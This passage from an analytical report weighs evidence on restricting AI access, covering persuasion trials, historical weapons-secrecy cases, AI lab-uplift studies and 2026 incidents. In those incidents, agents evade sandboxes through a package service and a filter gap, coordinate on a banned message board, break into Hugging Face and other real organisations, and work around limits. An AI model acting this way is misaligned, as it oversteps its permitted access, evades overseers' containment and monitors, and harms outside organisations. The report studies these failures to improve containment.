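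The most persuasive standard model, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on average. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, prompt and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

The trial also suggests that a rule keeping personal data from a political chatbot would hardly make it less persuasive, though many people worry that AI systems will use such data to persuade. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial views and reasons, increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. The rule would still be good for privacy.

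Limiting the conversation would reduce persuasion more. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. Allowing only one such message would therefore remove only about a third of the effect, and it would make the system useless as a chatbot.

General information helped the models most. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. A developer can't easily withhold general knowledge from a system meant to answer questions, and the models didn't need it to be accurate. When told to use information, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors themselves didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

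Small models could also become persuasive. In the study, a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, at least as large as that of an earlier GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from using persuasive AI.

The result doesn't apply directly to a gatekeeper. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's stated views on political positions, not their actions. Someone whose support for a housing policy rises by ten points has not broken a rule, risked a job or built something dangerous. The participants were also paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. The trial shows that text can moderately change average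 opinions, but not how often it could get a particular person to do something harmful.

### Alleged harm through conversation

Several private lawsuits against OpenAI allege far more serious effects on individuals. The plaintiffs, including bereaved families, claim that conversations with ChatGPT encouraged delusions or contributed to a suicide. OpenAI has denied liability in one such case and has introduced parental controls for ChatGPT.

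These are allegations, and we can't tell from the complaints alone what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so a harmful conversation before a death doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. But if the allegations are true, the harm came from what the chatbot wrote, and removing its browser or code interpreter would not have prevented it.

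The number of users also matters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. If conversation alone seriously harmed one user in a million, a service with 500 million users would harm 500 people, but a trial with 77,000 participants would probably not include any of them.

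## Evidence from people with limited information or equipment

Governments have long tried to stop the spread of nuclear and biological weapons by keeping designs secret and controlling equipment. These measures restrict people's access rather than that of AI systems, and a few cases show how much capable people achieved without secret information, equipment or practice.

### The Nth Country Experiment

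In May 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, began paying young physicists to design one without access to secrets. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and the laboratory wanted to know how easily the next, or "Nth", country could design its own.

Three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, took part. They had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. According to Nautilus, Livermore chose them for their ignorance of the subject. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. Their goal was a weapon powerful enough that having even a few would change how other countries dealt with a small state.

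The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work over two and a half years. Nobody built the design, and the government has released only a heavily redacted summary, but Livermore's own weapons experts appear to have judged the design credible.

If even one team can design a weapon without classified information, that information isn't necessary for the design. However, one success doesn't show how often other teams would succeed.

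The physicists still had years of training in physics and everything in the open literature. They also knew that nuclear weapons work, since the United States had used two in 1945, whereas the scientists who designed those two had begun without knowing this. Keeping a method secret rarely hides the fact that it exists, and knowing that it exists is enough reason to keep searching for it.

However, the physicists had no way to find out whether their design would work. The people who judged it had designed and tested weapons themselves. A small country without such experts would have had to build and test the weapon. The experiment shows that secrecy didn't protect the design, but it didn't measure the effect of limits on materials or testing.

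### The *Progressive* case

In 1979, Howard Morland made a similar attempt with much less training. He was a journalist and anti-nuclear activist who had once trained as an Air Force pilot. He used publicly available sources to write an article for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, that was supposed to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

The US Department of Energy sued to stop publication. It relied on a doctrine called "born secret", which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, regardless of its author or source. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, granted a temporary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article.

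The department was in effect making the mosaic argument, that harmless public facts can add up to a secret. A refusal can also reveal information. By suing, the department gave Morland and his readers a reason to think the article was at least partly right, which they could not have found in a library.

Morland's case is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment about what an outsider can work out. Nobody with access to the real designs has published a full assessment of his article, and it outlined how a weapon works in much less detail than a design that engineers could follow.

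### Knowledge that people can't easily write down

Both cases ended with a description on paper. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing and building a working weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice. Physics Today quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it and pass it on in documents. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can. For example, reading a manual doesn't teach anyone to balance on a bicycle.

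In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project at first thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller to stay away from the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he expected the design work there to be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

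The difference in staff numbers between Los Alamos and the team of three physicists at Livermore reflects more than tacit knowledge. Los Alamos had to build and test a weapon, while the Livermore team only had to describe one. Los Alamos was also doing the work for the first time, so some of its staff were making discoveries that later designers could read about.

A country needs much more than a design to build a nuclear weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists nuclear material, scientists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and a site for building and testing among the requirements. The Livermore physicists had their training and some computing support, but almost nothing else on the list. Reasoning alone can't produce nuclear material, and governments guard it closely. Nuclear weapons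 are therefore a favourable case for access restrictions, because at least one necessary ingredient is scarce, physical and hard to replace.

### Biological programmes and Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons don't require an equally scarce ingredient, so making them depends more on skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies these weapons at George Mason University, considers knowledge the more significant barrier. According to the university's summary of her views (George Mason University, 2024), even people who thoroughly understand the civilian uses of biological agents can't easily use that knowledge to make weapons. Much of the difficulty comes from how scientists share their practices and learn from one another.

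*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that these intangible factors limited small programmes, such as South Africa's, in the same way as large ones. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who can't talk freely about their work have trouble learning from each other. A group hiding from the police therefore develops less skill than it would if it could work openly.

One of her cases is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had plenty of money and university-trained scientists among its recruits. In the early 1990s it tried to make and use biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. But the group also made a chemical weapon and used it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

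Aum's failure with biological weapons shows that money and degrees are not enough to make them. Missing tacit knowledge may not have been the only reason, since the group was also secretive, hurried and badly run. The subway attack also shows that a barrier to one weapon may achieve little if a group can switch to another. Aum's failure is weak evidence about a capable AI system, which might avoid the group's mistakes of judgement but would still need somebody or something to do the physical work.

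### Why the barrier may be falling

The opposing view is that advances in science have made once-difficult experiments simple. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, calls this the standard narrative. Adalja had often presented it in lectures, but added that a lot of tacit knowledge is also needed. Because of this view, a US commission predicted in 2008 that there would be an attack with a weapon of mass destruction by 2013, most likely a biological one.

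No attack of the kind the commission feared had happened by then. This is only weak evidence against the idea that such weapons had become easy to make, because few people may have tried. Propensity and capability are as hard to separate in people as they are in models. People had also been predicting since the 1980s that each new technique in biology would remove the need for expertise, and the earlier predictions had been premature too. That record is a reason to doubt such predictions, but it doesn't rule out that a later technique will remove the need.

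Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies, including AI, create problems of their own that take new kinds of expertise to solve. This is plausible for a complicated instrument that only a specialist can repair, but less so for a service, because a customer who orders a finished product doesn't have to understand the machine that made it.

Whether knowledge is tacit also depends on how people communicate. A skill that is hard to describe in words may be easy to show on film, and some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. The historical record can't establish how much laboratory skill could be conveyed in these ways, because none of the earlier programmes had online video or AI models.

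### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested the question directly in the summer of 2025. It measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than with other sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A randomly chosen 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed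 their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks, researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
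| All three tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells only, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people completed all three tasks with AI models and five did so without, so one more success in the AI group would have made the groups' results almost equal. Nearly everyone did worse than the researchers and forecasters had expected.

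The numbers are small, so the estimate is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

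Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than their planned comparison.

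### What held the novices back

The models were most useful when a participant needed step-by-step instructions, as in growing cells. They were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Most novices didn't know enough to check for mistakes that an expert might have noticed.

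Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model.

That last result supports the objection to treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor. Some of what biologists used to learn in the lab can evidently be learned from online sources, probably including video. The other two tasks were much harder than expected, so the barrier varies by task, and experts were bad at predicting which tasks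 would be hard.

The trial also partly tests the argument about Alice, who builds what a confined system describes without fully understanding it. In the trial, 77 people had AI models to consult and a laboratory to work in, and 73 of them failed to complete the core tasks. But the models only answered questions and didn't plan the project or watch the work, and 40% of the AI group never showed them a picture. A system choosing its own helper would also look for someone with experience.

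The work in the trial was easier than it would be in practice. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one continuous project or to hide what they were doing. Because both groups had all the equipment they needed, the results can't show how much limits on equipment protect against harm.

### Novices at a computer

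AI made a much larger difference when the work involved no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight sets relevant to biological security. Ten participants with non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

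Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

On many of the tasks, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices would often have scored higher by copying the model's answer than by using their own judgement. The large uplift therefore doesn't mean that the novices had learned biology. In a laboratory, copying the answer isn't enough, because somebody has to carry out the procedure by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

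The study has other weaknesses. It was small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found exam questions posted in full online. For one virology task, the researchers gave the novices, but not the models, the paper it was based on. Even so, the difference between a fourfold gain on a computer and no clear gain in the laboratory is too large to dismiss.

The two studies used much the same models, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain their different results. Participants in both had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Opus 4. The laboratory group also got GPT-5, but only for about the last two weeks. Refusals don't explain the difference either, because Hong and colleagues had no safety classifiers running on their models, and 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants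 reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

This also limits what developers can expect from filtering biology out of a model's training text. A model without that knowledge would probably have been much less useful in the computer study, but in the laboratory trial, removing the models altogether made no clear difference to how many people finished.

### What newer models add

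The models in both studies were more than a year old by December 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk and took part in the computer study, has since examined several newer ones. In April 2026, it found that an unreleased OpenAI model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model, released to selected organisations in June, that set new records on three of four such tests and was also good at designing proteins on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places this model and its two smaller versions in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk.

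These scores measure knowledge and computer work, where the older models had already helped novices a lot. They don't show how well a novice would do in a laboratory with a newer model. Better models would probably give fewer wrong DNA sequences, which were one of the obstacles in the trial. They might help less with a participant's unsteady technique, unless they could watch through a camera and correct it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that newer systems could do.

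### Why experiments are still needed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins using reasoning and code. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target, which is a common starting point for new drugs. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Testing the proteins still required a laboratory, where researchers found evidence of binding across five targets.

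About 11% of the protein designs bound their targets, UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). That rate is impressive given the enormous number of possible designs, but about eight designs failed for every one that worked. Identifying the ones that worked required a laboratory.

If each design has an 11% chance and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

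1 − 0.89²⁰ = 0.90, or 90%.

A system that can test 20 designs does far better than one that must choose a single design without testing it. Access to a laboratory helps more here than considerably better designs would, since even a system with a 50% success rate would fail half the time with only one attempt.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because one misunderstanding about a target can ruin every design for it. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), for example, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed proteins for 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, but none of the designs for one target did.

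The models could partly predict which designs would work. Of the designs they ranked first, 49% bound to their targets, compared with 27% of all designs. The 27% and OpenAI's 11% come from different targets and methods, so they can't be used to judge which company's models are better.

In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, the models worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out what an expert designer knows about running such a project. It didn't specify which part of a target to aim for or what sequence to use. Many of the judgements involved would once have required an experienced colleague. Once someone had written down this tacit knowledge, a model could apply it without human input into any design decision.

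### Hired hands, contract laboratories and robots

An AI system that can't do physical work can rely on people to do it. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, two commercial laboratories made the proteins exactly as the models had designed them and measured whether they bound. The laboratories didn't know which model had produced a sequence or how it had ranked the design. Their staff already had the necessary practical skills, so neither the models nor the people who placed the orders had to learn them.

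A contract laboratory largely removes the barrier of tacit knowledge for standard work of this kind. But a person, not the models, chose the targets, supplied the computing account and placed the orders with the laboratories. The proteins were also harmless, and making and measuring them is a routine service. The experiment gives no reason to think that a respectable laboratory would make something dangerous for a customer who couldn't explain it.

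Skilled people can also make a model's advice more useful. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a standard method of copying DNA while scientists did the physical work. Over several rounds, efficiency rose 79-fold. Assembling DNA was also the step that novices using models in the Active Site trial struggled with most. The tasks differ, since the scientists were improving a working method and the novices were trying to get one to work for the first time. But the scientists could also carry out suggestions correctly and report what happened, which gave the model reliable results to reason from.

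Robots can do some laboratory work without a skilled person at the bench. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed a batch of experiments to make protein production cheaper, machines carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. They repeated this cycle six times. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant because the work involved one protein and one production system. An automated laboratory can also only do what its engineers have set it up to do, and people have to stock and maintain it.

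Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy applies to all of these arrangements. A legitimate customer can explain the project, answer questions and ask for help when something fails, but someone with a harmful aim has to hide it from the people doing the work or find people willing to take part. Splitting the project among several suppliers would hide its purpose better, but then no supplier would see enough of it to notice when the parts don't fit together. A capable AI system might coordinate the work better than Aum did, but it would also have to pay or persuade the people involved. The evidence that models can shift political opinions doesn't show that they could recruit accomplices.

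Outside help doesn't remove the time experiments take, either. If a project needs five two-week experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least ten weeks, however quickly the system thinks. Ordering many tests at once saves time only when they don't depend on each other, as with the 20 protein designs.

Customers of contract and automated laboratories therefore need the laboratory's permission rather than skills of their own. Those skills take years of practice to acquire, but an AI system with a payment account and a convincing story might get the use of someone else's. This makes a system's right to spend money and place orders as important for its developer to consider as direct control of equipment. It also makes checks on customers and orders more important for laboratories, because their staff may be the only people in a position to refuse.

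## Recorded cases of restricted systems in 2026

Unlike laboratory staff, who can refuse a suspicious order, a computer usually carries out any command with the right permissions. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that their developers believed were cut off from the internet. Sometimes the models got past a limit, and sometimes somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

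### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning. Many copies of a model worked at once as agents, each in its own sandbox. For many of the tasks, OpenAI had disabled internet access and contact between agents. But the agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

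Agents used this service to get around both limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant the activity was. Engineers fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which deleted the agents' messages. By July 8, agents had found other weaknesses in the rebuilt service and were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

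At that point OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards, turning off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products and the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no known solution. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

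Agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to a statement by OpenAI (2026), they also used four accounts on four other services. From July 13, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected.

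None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the required answer but wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they found it.

Hugging Face detected the activity, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, which was 54 days after the first unintended internet access. The company connected the two events the next day. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

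### How many agents took part

Incident reports rarely include the number of systems that did nothing wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an exception. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the week from July 7 to July 13.

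OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000, then 1% to 6% of the agents used the board and 1% to 4% joined the attack. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some others read the messages, judged the activity wrong and left.

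These figures suggest that the ban on contact between agents mattered more than it seemed to. Most agents never used the board, but more than half of those that did joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments, then shared what they had learned. If a developer tests one agent alone and finds it incapable of some harm, a thousand agents in contact may therefore still be capable of it.

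OpenAI withdrew the research model mainly responsible and kept it under restricted access. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI also began building sandboxes in which compromising one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they are trained or tested with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

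OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already studied this case closely when it made the calculation, and the monitoring may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

### The September incident

On September 20, an OpenAI agent got past another limit. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training task that involved searching the web. OpenAI had meant the agent to use an offline copy of the web, but the network filter enforcing this limit had a gap, which the agent used to reach a public chatbot service.

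OpenAI's safety case for the run, its written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch the breach, flagging it within 15 minutes according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

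OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, even though contacting a publicly available chatbot is much less serious than breaking into a company. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported on October 23 that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

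OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the model ran for about 9,000 seconds after the first alert. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt rather than from the first alert.

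The September incident happened after weeks of work on the weaknesses exposed in July. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but some gaps that an agent could find remained.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

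All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Both companies believed the machines were offline, but a misunderstanding between them had left the machines online, so the models did not have to bypass a restriction to reach the internet.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model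 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In a small example of substitution, the model in the Mythos 5 run needed something that cost money, tried and failed to obtain the money, and then found a free service that made the purchase unnecessary. Its lack of funds delayed the attack but did not prevent it.

The earliest of these runs was in April, and Anthropic identified all three incidents on July 24. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including one of a fourth incident. In that incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

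Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its first search began. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the conditions under which they resumed. A classifier now blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. Outside testers must check that the sandbox is sealed before every test and that the task can be solved. They must also word limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the set-up, which may be false.

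### What the repeat tests changed

In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they repeatedly said so in their reasoning. The later assessment withdraws part of this and concedes that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what it believed.

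Anthropic returned to particular points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Clearer evidence that the situation was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because it carried on in most of the repeats.

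Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would act against a real target.

Both of Anthropic's accounts can be partly true. The company still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. An access restriction would therefore have been enough to prevent them, whatever the models' inclinations. But the repeat tests show that the wrong information in the prompt doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour, and another mistake of this kind could have similar results.

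### When the internet was allowed

In August, OpenAI (2026) described tests in which UK AISI, an outside tester, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. UK AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. It did not tell them how they could use the internet, and no technical control enforced the limits on what they could do online.

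UK AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended scope of its tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and used an access key that another company's agent had left in public view. There is no evidence that either event damaged an outside system. The other 17 involved models from another company, and Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests. The tests started on July 25. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

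Anthropic reported a different group of cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model with web access met a narrower restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

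In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Haiku is one of Anthropic's small models, and filling in a public form takes no hacking skill, so restricting only a developer's most capable models would not have prevented this.

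### Limits that held

Some limits also appear to have worked. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. Models used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of anything outside the sandbox.

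The strength of this evidence depends on how many models tried to get out, which Anthropic does not report. Even if 1,000 serious attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, because at that rate 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. If hardly any models tried, the result is little evidence that the sandbox is secure. The finding also relies on monitors that can make mistakes. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

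Some barriers contained the damage after others failed. The public collection's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious software. Anthropic runs such tests on separate machines that can't reach its sensitive systems or customer data, and none of the four incidents affected either. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from.

Anthropic also checked whether the safeguards it had turned off would have blocked the three main incidents. It found that the classifiers in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the classifiers that supervise its coding product would have blocked two.

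### Propensity in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's later tests come closer to separating what a model tends to do from what it can do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

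The rate fell from 39% to 3.1% mostly because Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave. It is better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software, so it is very unlikely that it stayed inside more often because it couldn't get out. The fall therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is easier to confine, and if it did try to leave a properly built sandbox, it might succeed more often than Mythos 5 would. The 3.1% may also be too low for ordinary conditions, because Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested.

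A low propensity is less protective when a developer runs a model many times. In 10,000 runs inside the weakened sandbox, a model with a 39% rate would use something from outside about 3,900 times, and a model with a 3.1% rate about 310 times. Neither would do so in a sandbox with no usable flaw. Lowering propensity reduces the harm from a flaw, while removing the flaw protects against every model that would have used it. Developers need to do both because they can't be sure they have found every flaw.

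A model's tendency to cause harm also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have taken part, and in July hundreds of agents could often rely on a discovery made by one.

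### How the cases came to light

| Case | Began | Discovered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | May 26 (first internet access) | July 19 | Security alert, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (earliest) | July 24 | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
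| UK AISI's tests | July 25 (start of tests) | July 28 | Monitoring of data transfers |
| OpenAI's September incident | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Monitoring of the run |

Anthropic might have missed its four incidents if another company had not had a worse one first. A lack of reports from developers that have never searched their records is not evidence that their limits work. Companies also choose when to disclose incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI delayed disclosing a case in which agents took over a wiki page and used it as a message board. OpenAI is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents.

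The available totals don't show how often Claude attacks real systems when a test is online by mistake. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which internet access seemed possible, and many of those may have been properly isolated from the internet. Seven runs out of 481 million is even less informative, because that search deliberately included many transcripts with no hacking task. To calculate a useful failure rate, a developer would need to know how many runs had an open connection and how many of those gave the model a reason to use it.

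Conditions in the tests also differed from ordinary use. In most of the serious cases, the developer had turned off safeguards and told the model to attack something, and some of the tasks were impossible. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. That is plausible for break-ins, but the test conditions can't explain every case. OpenAI's September agent was doing a search task, and some of the cases in Anthropic's October report came from its staff's everyday use of Claude.

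### Faulty set-ups or capable agents

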